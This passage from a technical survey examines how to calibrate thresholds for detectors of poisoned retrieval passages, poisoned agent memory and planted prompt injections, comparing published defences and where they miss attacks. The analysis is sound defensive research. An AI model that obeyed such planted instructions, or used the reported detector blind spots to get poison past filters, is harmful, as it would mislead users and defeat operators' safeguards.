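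A common alternative is to set the threshold at the mean of the clean scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) applies this rule to an AI agent's memory, a store of notes that the agent retrieves in later sessions. An attacker can poison this memory much as they would a document collection. The basic version of the filter scores a new entry by its highest cosine similarity to any recent query, and the deployed version averages this with the entry's mean similarity to those queries. The filter rejects the entry before storage if its score exceeds μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of benign entries and κ is a number the operator chooses.

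A mean and a standard deviation are easier to estimate from a small sample than an extreme quantile, but the FPR for a given κ depends on the distribution. If scores follow a bell curve, κ = 3 gives an FPR of 0.13%. The maximum of many values often follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer right tail, and κ = 3 then gives 1.2%. With no assumption about the shape, the FPR could be as high as 10%. An operator who uses this rule should therefore count how many clean entries exceed the threshold.

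SearchInject sets its threshold to catch as many malicious pages as possible while flagging at most 0.5% of clean ones. The clean pages almost entirely determine this threshold. Lowering it never reduces the number of malicious pages caught, so the best choice is the lowest threshold within the 0.5% limit, which is the 99.5th percentile of the clean scores. Malicious pages only break ties between thresholds that catch the same number of them. They matter much more in training the score.

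Some designers choose the threshold from known attacks instead. *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses each retrieved passage as a query and compares the resulting ranking with the original one. The two rankings tend to agree for poisoned passages, because passages that target the same question resemble one another. A passage's score is its similarity to the original query divided by one minus the correlation between the rankings. With a similarity of 0.8, a passage scores 1.0 if the correlation is 0.2 and 2.7 if it is 0.7. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 after looking at the scores of PoisonedRAG passages on MS MARCO.

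This threshold seems to remove many clean passages. Gao and colleagues don't report an FPR, but with no attack, the accuracy of one generator on MS MARCO fell from 81% to 60% when they added the filter. The threshold also did almost nothing against planted instructions. In their main results, these succeeded for 26% of questions without any defence, with each of three retrievers, and for 22%, 27% and 25% with BiRD. Gao and colleagues argue that the threshold carries over to this attack because BiRD did better than three other defences, but that comparison leaves out the undefended system.

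Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose FilterRAG, which measures how densely a passage repeats the words of the question and of the answer that a small language model draws from it. They tried five thresholds against PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, with GPT-4 as the generator:

| Threshold | Poisoned share of the passages kept | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
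|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

Their default is 0.2, which gave the highest accuracy of the five thresholds. They also report the 84.0% as their main result for this dataset and generator, so they did not check the choice on fresh MS MARCO data. The same threshold did work on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, though against the same attack. The mix of test passages is a bigger concern, because every query came with two poisoned passages and two clean ones. In a real system, most queries retrieve no poisoned passages, so a threshold of 0.3 might give more correct answers because it removes fewer clean passages.

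### A quantile with a guarantee

An operator can use split-conformal calibration to set the threshold at a quantile of clean-passage scores that keeps the probability of removing a new clean passage at or below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and follows from counting ranks.

Suppose the operator has n clean calibration scores and then scores a new clean passage. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to n + 1 (highest).

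Now set the threshold at the r-th lowest calibration score. The filter removes the new passage only if its score exceeds at least r of the calibration scores, so its rank must be r + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − r such ranks, which gives:

P(removal) = (n + 1 − r) / (n + 1)

This is at most a, the target FPR, when r is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). The lowest threshold that meets the target is therefore the calibration score with rank:

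r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If some scores are tied, the probability of removal can only be lower.

With 20 calibration scores, the strictest available threshold is the highest score. A new clean passage scores above it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Twenty scores are therefore enough for a 5% target but not a 1% target, for which the formula gives r = 21 and there is no 21st score. An operator needs at least 99 clean scores for a 1% target and at least 999 for a 0.1% target.

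An ordinary percentile can miss the target in small samples. If the operator has 100 scores and uses the 99th as the threshold, a new clean passage has a 2/101 chance of removal, almost twice the 1% target. Under the split-conformal rule, the threshold is the 100th score and the chance is 1/101. With 1,000 scores, the two thresholds are the 990th and 991st scores, and the chances are 1.1% and 1.0%.

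The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples an operator might draw, so the FPR of any one frozen threshold may be higher or lower than the target. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, this FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − r and r. With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the distribution is Beta(10, 991), so the FPR has a mean of 1.0% and falls between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. The 95% range is 0.03% to 3.6% with 100 scores, and 0.8% to 1.2% with 10,000.

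An operator who wants more certainty can use a higher threshold. With 1,000 scores, setting the threshold at the 996th instead of the 991st gives a 97% chance that the true FPR is at most 1%. The average FPR is then 0.5%, and the filter will usually catch less poison.

In SearchInject, the FPR slightly exceeded the cap of 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues froze the threshold that had flagged 0.498% of the clean pages in calibration and tested it on 300 new queries with three retrieval methods. The FPRs were 0.59%, 0.62% and 0.65%.

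Zhou and colleagues say that their rule doesn't guarantee the cap on new data. They don't report how many clean results they calibrated on, so readers can't tell how much of the excess comes from sampling error and how much from differences between the two sets of queries. A page that came up for several queries was also counted several times, which makes the effective sample smaller than the raw count. All three rates are too high, but the tests used the same queries and threshold, so this is weaker evidence of a real shift than three independent tests would give. The excess amounts to one or two additional clean pages per thousand.

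Tied scores can cause a larger problem. Szczepaniak and colleagues tried to set the threshold of their own detector, DeFuse, for an FPR of 1% on text that an AI agent had read through its tools. They couldn't, because 4.5% of the benign texts scored 0.9999 or higher. The nearest threshold that met the target had an FPR of only 0.10%, and at that setting the attack still succeeded in 25.8% of cases, compared with 34.3% without a defence. Allowing an FPR of 5% reduced the success rate to 3.0%. The split-conformal guarantee still holds when scores are tied, but an operator should check the achieved FPR, since a rate far below the target may mean that the filter is missing poison it could catch.

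### Calibration passages that differ from retrieved ones

Exchangeability requires the calibration passages to resemble the clean passages that the filter will receive. A random sample from the collection usually doesn't, since the filter receives only passages that rank highly for some query.

This is a serious problem for RAGuard's similarity test. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, a retrieved passage fails if its similarity to the query is above the 97.5th percentile for the random sample. The Natural Questions collection has about 2.68 million passages, so about 67,000 are above the 97.5th percentile for any given question. The 15 retrieved passages are the most similar in the collection, so all of them should fail, clean or not. If the filter then retrieved 30 passages, those would fail too.

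Cheng and colleagues report an FPR of 2.8% against PoisonedRAG on this dataset, and 4.3% with no attack, so their experiments can't have used the rule exactly as written. Perhaps they measured the sample's similarities differently, for example against queries for which those passages were relevant. An operator who wants to use RAGuard first has to work out how to measure these similarities.

The two perplexity tests depend less on where the sample comes from, because retrieved passages are probably written much like the rest of the collection, though those that rank highly may be shorter or more direct than average.

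Kumar and Sahaym set RAGuard's thresholds using clean passages near the top of the retrieval results. Across four collections, the measured false-positive rate was 9.8%, against a target of 10%. This method works when the calibration passages match the ones the filter screens.

They set the perplexity filter's threshold in the same way for a target FPR of 1%, and it removed 0.3% of the clean passages. This shortfall may not mean much, because with at most 200 calibration passages for each threshold, the FPR on a single collection could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 2.8%.

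MEMSAD has a different form of the same problem, because its scores depend on both the entry and recent queries. Suppose clean entries' scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05 at calibration. With κ = 2, the threshold is 0.40. If users then start asking about a subject that the memory covers well, new clean entries on that subject might average 0.45 with the same standard deviation. If their scores are normally distributed, about 84% of them would exceed the threshold. Poisoned entries' scores might rise too. The detector would then still rank them above the clean entries, but the filter would reject most of both.

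The basic score also rises as the history grows, because the maximum similarity to 200 queries can't be lower than the maximum to the first 20. A threshold set on the first day of use will therefore probably be too low a month later. Recalculating μ and σ as the history changes should help, as long as the benign entries used still resemble new ones.

For the same reason, an operator should repeat the calibration after ordinary changes to a RAG system. A new encoder changes every similarity, and a different passage length changes the perplexities. Adding many documents on a new subject changes both the passages and their competitors for the top ranks. BiRD's threshold of 2.5 is particularly sensitive to the choice of retriever because its score is proportional to the retriever's similarity measure.

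### Poison in the calibration set

The argument so far depends on the calibration passages being clean. Kumar and Sahaym state this as a condition of their threat model, but an operator who fears that the collection contains poisoned passages can't assume it.

A few poisoned passages in the calibration set raise the threshold, so the filter removes less clean text but also less poison. With 1,000 calibration passages and a 1% target FPR, the threshold is the 991st-lowest score. Suppose 20 of the passages are poisoned and score higher than every clean passage. The threshold is then the 11th-lowest poisoned score. A new poisoned passage of the same type has an 11/21 chance of scoring at or below it, so the filter misses about half of the poison. With a clean calibration set, it would catch nearly all of it. A test on clean passages would not reveal the mistake, because the FPR would be low.

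A random sample is unlikely to contain poisoned passages. PoisonedRAG planted 500 among the 2.68 million passages in the Natural Questions collection, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.19 of them on average. Sampling from the top results is riskier, because a single targeted query can contribute five poisoned passages. But a random sample doesn't resemble retrieved passages as top results do, so the operator has to weigh that resemblance against the higher risk of poison.

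A reasonable compromise is to take the top results for many ordinary queries, but from a trusted copy of the collection, such as a snapshot that predates public editing or a subset from vetted sources. In PoisonedRAG's tests, planted passages turned up for very few queries other than the target questions, so spreading the sample over many queries also keeps their share of the sample small. An operator can also inspect the highest-scoring calibration passages by hand. Only about the top 1% determine the threshold, so that means reading about ten passages out of 1,000.

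### Too few passages to fit the score

Some detectors estimate the score itself from clean passages, which takes far more data than setting the threshold. DRS, for example, estimates how clean embeddings spread in hundreds of directions.

A spread estimated from a set of passages fits those passages better than new ones. When there are fewer passages than dimensions, the difference is so large that a threshold set using the same passages is far too low.

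Having more passages than dimensions reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an operator estimates the full covariance of 384-dimensional Gaussian embeddings from 1,000 clean passages and scores each passage by its squared distance from the mean, scaled by that covariance. The scores of the 1,000 fitted passages average about 384, while those of new clean passages from the same distribution average about 625. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the fitted scores would therefore remove most new clean passages.

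The remedy is to fit the score on one set of clean passages and set the threshold on another. The scores in the second set are then inflated by the same amount as those of new passages, so the split-conformal guarantee applies again. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the original DRS evaluation took its 99th percentile from the passages used for fitting, and reported a target FPR but no measured FPR.

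Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold on held-out passages in their own test of DRS, but the measured FPR across four collections was 10.3%, against a target of 1%. One possible cause is that the calibration passages came from the top 50 results for each query, while the filter screened a shorter list. Passages at rank 40 may be less closely related to the query than those at the top, and their embeddings could be distributed differently. The held-out halves were also small, which may have contributed.

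### Long documents

A detector that looks for a short suspicious string in a long document often scores the document in pieces and keeps the highest score. DeFuse uses 15-word windows that advance five words at a time. Scoring in pieces prevents harmless text from diluting the signal, but it also gives a long clean document more chances to exceed the threshold.

If each window of a clean document has a probability p of exceeding the threshold and the windows are independent, a document with N windows exceeds it with probability:

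1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 1%, this is 6% for a document with six windows and 98% for one with 402. In tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues with a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse's FPR rose from 6.4% for 20-word emails to 100% for 2,000-word ones, while its AUROC fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9978.

They also set a threshold for an FPR of 5% on emails from Enron, a former energy company, and applied it unchanged to other collections:

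| Clean documents | Median length in words | Windows | AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 200 | 38 | 0.9997 | 5.8% |
| Hillary Clinton emails | 200 | 38 | 0.9997 | 9.3% |
| C4 (web pages) | 212 | 40 | 0.9985 | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia | 979 | 193 | 0.9942 | 46.0% |
| GovReport (US government reports) | 6,690 | 1,335 | 0.9939 | 83.9% |

DeFuse caught at least 99.9% of the malicious documents in every collection, so its TPR does not reveal the problem either. When Szczepaniak and colleagues cut all documents to 100 words and reset the threshold on Enron emails, the FPR stayed between 3.6% and 8.5%.

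They attribute the increase to the number of windows, not to differences in subject or style. That seems mostly right, but it doesn't explain the whole table. The typical C4 page has almost the same number of windows as the typical Enron email, yet its FPR is three times as high. If every collection had Enron's FPR per window, the formula would give about 6% for C4, 26% for Wikipedia and 88% for GovReport. Some very long pages could account for the excess in C4, since the table gives only typical lengths, but a detector trained on emails may also be more likely to flag web text.

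Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to the length of the document. For a document-level target of a, the target for each window would be:

1 − (1 − a)^(1/N)

With a = 5% and 1,335 windows, the formula gives about 0.004%, so an operator would need roughly 26,000 clean windows to estimate the threshold. The formula is probably stricter than necessary, because neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and so aren't independent. A simpler method is to group clean documents by length and calibrate each group on the documents' final scores. Many RAG systems avoid most of the problem by splitting documents into passages of similar length before indexing them.

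### Several tests at once

A filter that removes a passage for failing any one of several tests has a higher FPR than each test alone. RAGuard flags the 2.5% of clean passages with the highest perplexity difference and the 2.5% with the lowest. That makes 5% in total, although Cheng and colleagues write that at most 2.5% of benign passages fall outside the two thresholds. The tests for maximum perplexity and text similarity each flag another 2.5%, so the filter's overall FPR can be up to 10%.

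The exact FPR depends on how much the tests overlap. It would be 10% if no clean passage failed more than one test, 9.7% if the three scores were independent, and as low as 5% if every passage that failed one of the other tests also had an extreme perplexity difference. The 9.8% that Kumar and Sahaym measured suggests little overlap.

An operator who wants a total FPR of 1% can allot 0.25% to each of the four tails, which requires at least 399 clean passages under the split-conformal rule. This keeps the total within 1% but can be stricter than necessary when the tests flag the same clean passages. Alternatively, the operator can combine the tests into one score by converting each raw score to its percentile among a first set of clean passages and taking each passage's most extreme percentile. A single threshold, set using the combined scores of a second clean set, then accounts for any overlap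 between tests.

Combining miss rates is harder, because a poisoned passage gets through only if it passes every test. Cheng and colleagues offer a theorem that covers this case. They write ρ for the poisoned share of the collection and β for the filter's total miss rate, which they take to be at most the product of the three tests' miss rates. If the generator answers correctly whenever more than half of its k passages are clean, the theorem states that the share of correct answers is at least:

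1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓ × (½ − ρβ)² × ρβ

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that passing one test doesn't make a passage more likely to pass the others. If each of the three tests misses 30% of the poisoned passages, the product is 2.7%. But the tests may all miss the same fluent passages, in which case the total miss rate is 30%. The two perplexity tests could realistically overlap in this way, since both measure unusual wording.

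The theorem also treats ρ as the chance that a retrieved passage is poisoned. In the Natural Questions experiments, 500 planted passages among 2.68 million make ρ about 0.02%. But the attacker writes those passages to be retrieved, and when five of them appear among the 15 results for a target question, they make up 33% of the results.

Even if its assumptions hold, the bound guarantees very little. The largest possible value of c is 1/162, which occurs when ρβ is 1/6. With k = 5, the theorem guarantees that at least 3% of the answers are correct. A 95% guarantee would require the generator to read about 485 passages. The bound also shrinks towards zero as the filter improves, because c contains ρβ as a factor.

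The cause seems to be an error in the proof. Substituting the terms into the inequality that Cheng and colleagues use gives (½ − ρβ)² divided by 3ρβ, but they multiply by ρβ instead. Correcting this wouldn't be enough, because the standard form of the inequality applies only when ρβ is at least ¼, far higher than in a system with a working filter. The theorem adds no assurance beyond RAGuard's measured accuracy, which doesn't depend on it.

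### From passages to queries

A low FPR per passage can still affect many queries. If removals are independent and a filter removes 1% of clean passages, a query that retrieves ten clean passages has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, chance of losing at least one. For the 15 passages that RAGuard screens, the chance is 14%. At an FPR of 10% per passage, 79% of queries with 15 clean passages would lose at least one.

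Removals probably cluster by query in practice, since the passages for one query share a subject and often a style. Fewer queries are then affected, but some lose several passages at once. Losing one clean passage may do little harm if the next one in the ranking contains the same facts. The loss matters more when only one passage in the collection answers the question.

To limit the share of affected queries directly, an operator can calibrate on queries instead of passages. For each clean query, the operator records the highest score among its retrieved passages and applies the split-conformal rule to these maxima. With 99 queries and a target of 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 99 values, and a new clean query has at most a 1% chance of losing any passage. This guarantee requires only that the queries are exchangeable, so the scores within a query can be related in any way. But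 the threshold is stricter than one that removes 1% of clean passages. With ten independent passages per query, it corresponds to an FPR of about 0.1% per passage, so the filter catches only poison that scores above nearly all clean text.

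## Choosing the threshold by cost and by how common poison is

Setting the threshold at a quantile of clean scores fixes the FPR but gives no basis for choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%. The operator can pick a target anyway and try to catch as much poison as possible within it, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. The alternative is to estimate how much harm each kind of error does and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total harm.

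Both approaches rank passages in the same way. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a passage, meaning how much more common its traits are among poisoned passages than among clean ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no filter with the same FPR has a higher TPR than one that removes the passages with the highest L. A filter that minimises cost also removes the passages with the highest L, but its cut-off depends on the costs and on the prevalence π, the share of screened passages that are poisoned:

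odds that a passage is poisoned = L × π / (1 − π)

If 1% of passages are poisoned and a passage's traits are five times as common among poisoned passages as among clean ones, the odds that it is poisoned are 5 × 1/99, which is a probability of 4.8%.

No operator knows L exactly, because attackers decide what poison looks like. Setting a fixed-FPR threshold requires only clean passages, but setting a cost-based one requires an estimate of how common poison is, a ratio of costs, and a score that works as a probability.

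### Elkan's rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold that minimises expected cost. Suppose a false removal costs 1, a miss costs r, and a passage has probability p of being poisoned. Removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and letting it through has an expected cost of r × p. Removal is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ r × p, which gives:

remove if p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

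With r = 1, the filter removes passages that are at least 50% likely to be poisoned. With r = 20, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. A passage with a 10% chance of being poisoned then has an expected cost of 2.0 if the filter keeps it and 0.9 if the filter removes it, so the filter should remove it even though it is probably clean. Elkan gives a similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

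Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For a RAG filter, a convenient baseline is the prompt without the passage. Removing a passage then has zero cost, keeping a clean one brings a benefit, and keeping a poisoned one does harm. The ratio r is the harm divided by the benefit. An operator who counts the benefit of a clean passage both as a gain from keeping it and as a cost of removing it has counted it twice.

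The ratio probably varies a lot between questions. A clean passage adds little if four others contain the same fact, and a false drug dose does more harm than a false film date. Kumar and Sahaym simplify by using one ratio per deployment. They give 1, 5, 10 and 20 as illustrations and leave the real values to whoever governs the system.

### Sending doubtful passages to review

An operator can also send a passage to a person or a slower, more accurate model. C. K. Chow worked out when this is worthwhile, most famously in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule that a classifier should decline to decide when the expected loss from its best decision exceeds the loss from declining.

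If a review costs c and always finds the right answer, it is the cheapest option when:

c / r < p < 1 − c

With r = 20 and c = 0.2, the filter lets a passage through if p is below 1%, removes it if p is above 80% and sends it to review in between. At p = 30%, the expected cost is 6.0 for letting the passage through, 0.7 for removing it and 0.2 for reviewing it. The review range shrinks as c rises and disappears when c reaches r / (1 + r), which is 0.95 for r = 20 and 0.5 for r = 1.

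A fixed penalty for each review doesn't suit every system. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers cases where reviewers can handle only a limited number of items, so the operator caps the share sent to them instead. A person can't check a passage while a user waits for an answer, so live review would have to use another model. Kumar and Sahaym include a review option in their cost formula, but none of their main tests uses it.

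### Checking that scores are probabilities

Elkan's and Chow's rules compare the score with a particular probability, so they need probability calibration, unlike a quantile threshold. If 30% of the passages scored 0.03 are poisoned, a filter with r = 20 lets them all through when it should remove them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and reviews when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

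The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N passages into bins by score and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of its passages that are poisoned:

ECE = the sum over bins of (passages in the bin / N) × |mean score − poisoned share|

Suppose 800 passages have a mean score of 0.05 and 10% of them are poisoned, while another 200 have a mean score of 0.60 and 50% are poisoned. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

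A low ECE doesn't show that a detector is useful. If 7% of passages are poisoned, a detector that scores every passage 0.07 has an ECE of zero but can't tell any two passages apart. Conversely, Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type of probability model, tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding their best threshold by experiment. For a poison filter, this requires labelled examples of poison that resemble future attacks.

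### Correcting for a new prevalence

A score that is calibrated in testing becomes miscalibrated when poison becomes rarer or more common. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. If b is the prevalence in the calibration data and b′ is the prevalence in use:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their learned detector on data in which 34.3% of the passages were poisoned. A passage that scores 0.5 has odds of 1 of being poisoned. If only 1% of passages in use were poisoned, its odds would be 1 × 0.0101 / 0.522 = 0.0193, a probability of about 0.019. A filter with r = 20 would remove the passage on its original score and keep it on the corrected one.

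The operator can correct the threshold instead of the scores, with the same result:

| Prevalence in use | Corrected value of a score of 0.5 | Threshold on the original score, r = 1 | Threshold on the original score, r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.3% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.019 | 0.981 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.96 |

The correction assumes that only the proportions of poisoned and clean passages have changed, and that each kind still looks as it did in the calibration data. This assumption fails when a new attack produces poisoned passages that look different.

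The operator also has to know the new prevalence, which attackers control and can change overnight. Prevalence also varies widely between questions, because poison can fill the results for a targeted question and be absent from almost all others. It is safer to work out the threshold for a range of plausible prevalences than to rely on one estimate.

### One poisoned passage in a thousand

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a filter with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01 removes mostly clean passages. Of 100,000 passages, 100 are poisoned, and the filter removes 90 of them. It also removes 999 of the 99,900 clean passages. Precision is 90 / 1,089, or 8.3%, so the filter removes about 11 clean passages for every poisoned one.

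This may be acceptable for automatic removal. Compared with no filter, it prevents 90 misses but causes 999 false removals, so the filter is worth using if a miss is more than 11.1 times as bad as a false removal. It is therefore useful at r = 20 but harmful at r = 1.

Even at r = 20, the threshold may be too low, because Elkan's rule applies to each passage, while precision is an average over all removed passages. Passages with very high scores could raise that average to 8.3% even if passages just above the threshold are less than 4.8% likely to be poisoned. In that case, the operator would do better to keep the passages just above the threshold.

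The same threshold would work badly for alerts. Security staff would have to examine 1,089 passages to find 90 poisoned ones, and they might well stop reading the alerts. An operator can set a higher threshold for alerts than for removals. If that threshold caught 60% of the poison at an FPR of 0.01%, staff would see 60 poisoned passages and about ten clean ones.

### A test of thresholds based on cost

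To test whether a cost-based threshold changes what a filter does, Kumar and Sahaym compared three thresholds on their learned detector: a fixed 0.5, Elkan's threshold, and Elkan's threshold adjusted for trust in the passage's source. The test had 26 cells, each a combination of collection, attack and poison version. Each cell had 2,000 scored passages from five runs over largely the same 400 passages.

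In 12 of the 26 cells, the three rules made the same decision on every passage. Cues in the test poison had pushed the scores close to 0 or 1, so no passage scored between the thresholds. Elkan's threshold is 0.5 when r = 1, so it always agrees with the fixed threshold in those cells. According to the paper's text, r = 1 in five of the 12 cells, but its table shows only two. By the table's count, the rules could have differed in the other ten.

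Elkan's threshold did lower the estimated harm in some other cells. Harm is calculated per 1,000 queries, counting each false removal as 1 and each miss as r. On medical passages without the copied question, it fell from 1,600 to 900. On legal contracts with the poison padded to the length of clean text, it fell from 4,195 to 2,585, while the miss rate fell from 6.3% to 3.6% and the FPR rose from 4.1% to 8.1%.

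The legal result depends heavily on the share of poisoned passages in the test. Its error rates and harm figures are consistent with an r of 10 and about 65% of passages being poisoned. At that prevalence, removing every passage would give a harm of about 3,500, less than with the fixed threshold. Kumar and Sahaym also applied a cost-based threshold to two other scores on this collection. Harm fell from 50,100 to 3,725 with perplexity and from 18,460 to 3,915 with RAGuard's score, so both filters did slightly worse than removing everything.

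If the error rates stayed the same and 1% of passages were poisoned, the lower threshold would raise the learned detector's harm from about 470 to about 840. The lower threshold reduces harm only if more than about 13% of passages are poisoned. A correct adjustment for prevalence would avoid the increase by raising the threshold.

The one time Kumar and Sahaym tried such an adjustment, it didn't help. Harm stayed the same on the medical and financial collections and rose from 200 to 325 on the legal one. About 75% of the passages in the legal test were poisoned, and the filter already caught practically all of them. Adjusting for the higher prevalence raised every score, which could only add false removals. The adjustment should have reduced expected harm if the scores were well calibrated, so they most likely weren't accurate probabilities.

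### Detectors that miss with near-certainty

Cost rules and review both fail if a detector gives poison a score close to zero. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how often this happens with three released detectors of planted instructions: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign prompts, for a target FPR of 1%, and then kept it fixed.

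The detectors then screened other kinds of text, including 778 clean emails and tables. Biswas made attacks by adding instructions to such documents. Sixty contained scams or misinformation, and 150 were "hijacks", which change the form of the model's output, for example by making it reply in code or emoji. The test also included 396 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules.

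| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hijacks missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Clean documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% |

Biswas's main measure is severity, the mean of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to estimate it, while the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas concludes that the detectors are almost certain whenever they are wrong.

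Much of that consistency comes from the definition. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.004 forces severity above 0.996, as Biswas acknowledges. Missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.01, which is more informative. An operator who treated these scores as probabilities and used r = 20 would set the threshold at 0.048, higher than all three frozen thresholds, and would miss at least as many attacks. Reviewing passages that score between 0.01 and 0.8 wouldn't help much, since most of the missed attacks probably score below that range. Biswas makes the same argument against review based on the detector's confidence but doesn't test it.

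The ECE gave little indication of the problem. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on scams and misinformation, it was 0.062 over all documents and 0.907 over the attacks alone. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can have a high error on attacks alone, because it gives some of them low probabilities, so the second figure does not by itself show the severe miscalibration that Biswas infers from it. The first figure is still a good reason not to rely on the ECE, because attacks made up 7.2% of that test, and a detector that scored every document zero would have had an ECE of 0.072, which is almost as low.

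A better threshold would not have fixed these detectors. When Biswas reset the thresholds on the clean documents, again for an FPR of 1%, the detectors still missed 96% to 100% of the hijacks. A fourth detector, a general language model asked whether the text contained an injection, may be easier to fix. It ranked hijacks above clean documents fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but missed 80.5% of the hijacks at the frozen threshold. Its FPR on the clean documents was only 0.1%, so there was room to lower the threshold. Biswas attributes the misses to the threshold alone, but doesn't report the miss rate at a better one.

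Biswas also describes three earlier measurements and why they were withdrawn:

- Scoring the planted instructions by themselves gave a severity near 0.99, but real attacks of this kind sit inside a document.
- A detector that Biswas trained on standalone prompts flagged almost every document, clean or not. It had learned to recognise unfamiliar kinds of text.
- Scoring the full set of planted instructions again gave a severity near 0.99, but many of them were harmless requests, such as recommending a book, which a detector may be right to pass.

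So two invalid measurements produced almost the same severity as the final one, which is another reason to give more weight to the miss rates. The final set may still contain some harmless requests. Biswas mentions translation as an example of a benign task but counts translation instructions as hijacks. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed these more often than any other type. Leaving them out lowers the two detectors' miss rates on hijacks only slightly, from 69% to 64% and 66%.

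## The true-positive rate and what it counts

A filter that removes every passage has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 100%, and one that removes 30% of passages at random has a TPR of about 30%. A TPR is therefore informative only alongside the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate

Lowering a filter's threshold can raise its TPR, so for a fair comparison, evaluators first set every filter to the same FPR, usually 1% or 5%. For a 1% FPR, they find the score that 1% of the clean texts exceed on each filter and count the poisoned texts that score above it.

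Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 released detectors of planted instructions in this way. The detectors screened the text that an AI agent's tools return, such as emails and calendar entries, which is much like screening retrieved passages. Liu also asked two general language models whether each text tried to make the agent do something the user hadn't requested. Four of the results on AgentDojo, a simulation of office, banking and travel tasks, were:

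| Detector | TPR at default threshold | FPR at default threshold | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 58.6% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 73.1% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general model) | 77.5% | 6.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general model) | 87.0% | 11.8% | 55.3% |

At the default thresholds, PIGuard catches almost as many attacks as the Qwen model. At an FPR of 1% it catches almost none, because a few clean tool outputs score higher than nearly all the planted instructions. PIGuard gives its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that only confirms a password change.

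An improvement at the default threshold may not help at a low FPR. When Liu removed the field names from the tool outputs, PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in its TPR. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

A comparison at 5% FPR is steadier than one at 1%, because more clean texts lie above the threshold. But the best filter at 5% may not be the best at 1%, so the comparison should use an FPR the operator could accept. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same clean texts used to measure the FPR, which favours the detectors.

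### What the rate is a share of

Suppose an attacker plants five passages for each of 100 questions. The retriever returns 400 of the 500 passages, and the filter removes 360 of those. The 40 missed passages belong to 25 questions. Without the filter, the generator would have given the attacker's answer to 60 questions, and the filter removes all the poison for 42 of them. An evaluator could report any of these rates:

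| What the evaluator counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retrieved poisoned passages that the filter removes | 360 / 400 = 90% |
| Planted passages that the filter removes | 360 / 500 = 72% |
| Planted passages that never reach the generator | 460 / 500 = 92% |
| Attacked questions with no poison left | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| Otherwise successful attacks with no poison left | 42 / 60 = 70% |

The 90% is the TPR of a retrieval-stage filter. The 72% also includes poisoned passages that were never retrieved and counts them as misses, while the 92% counts them as detections. RevPRAG inspects the generator's activations, and its TPR is the share of poisoned responses that it detects, so it isn't comparable with a rate for passages.

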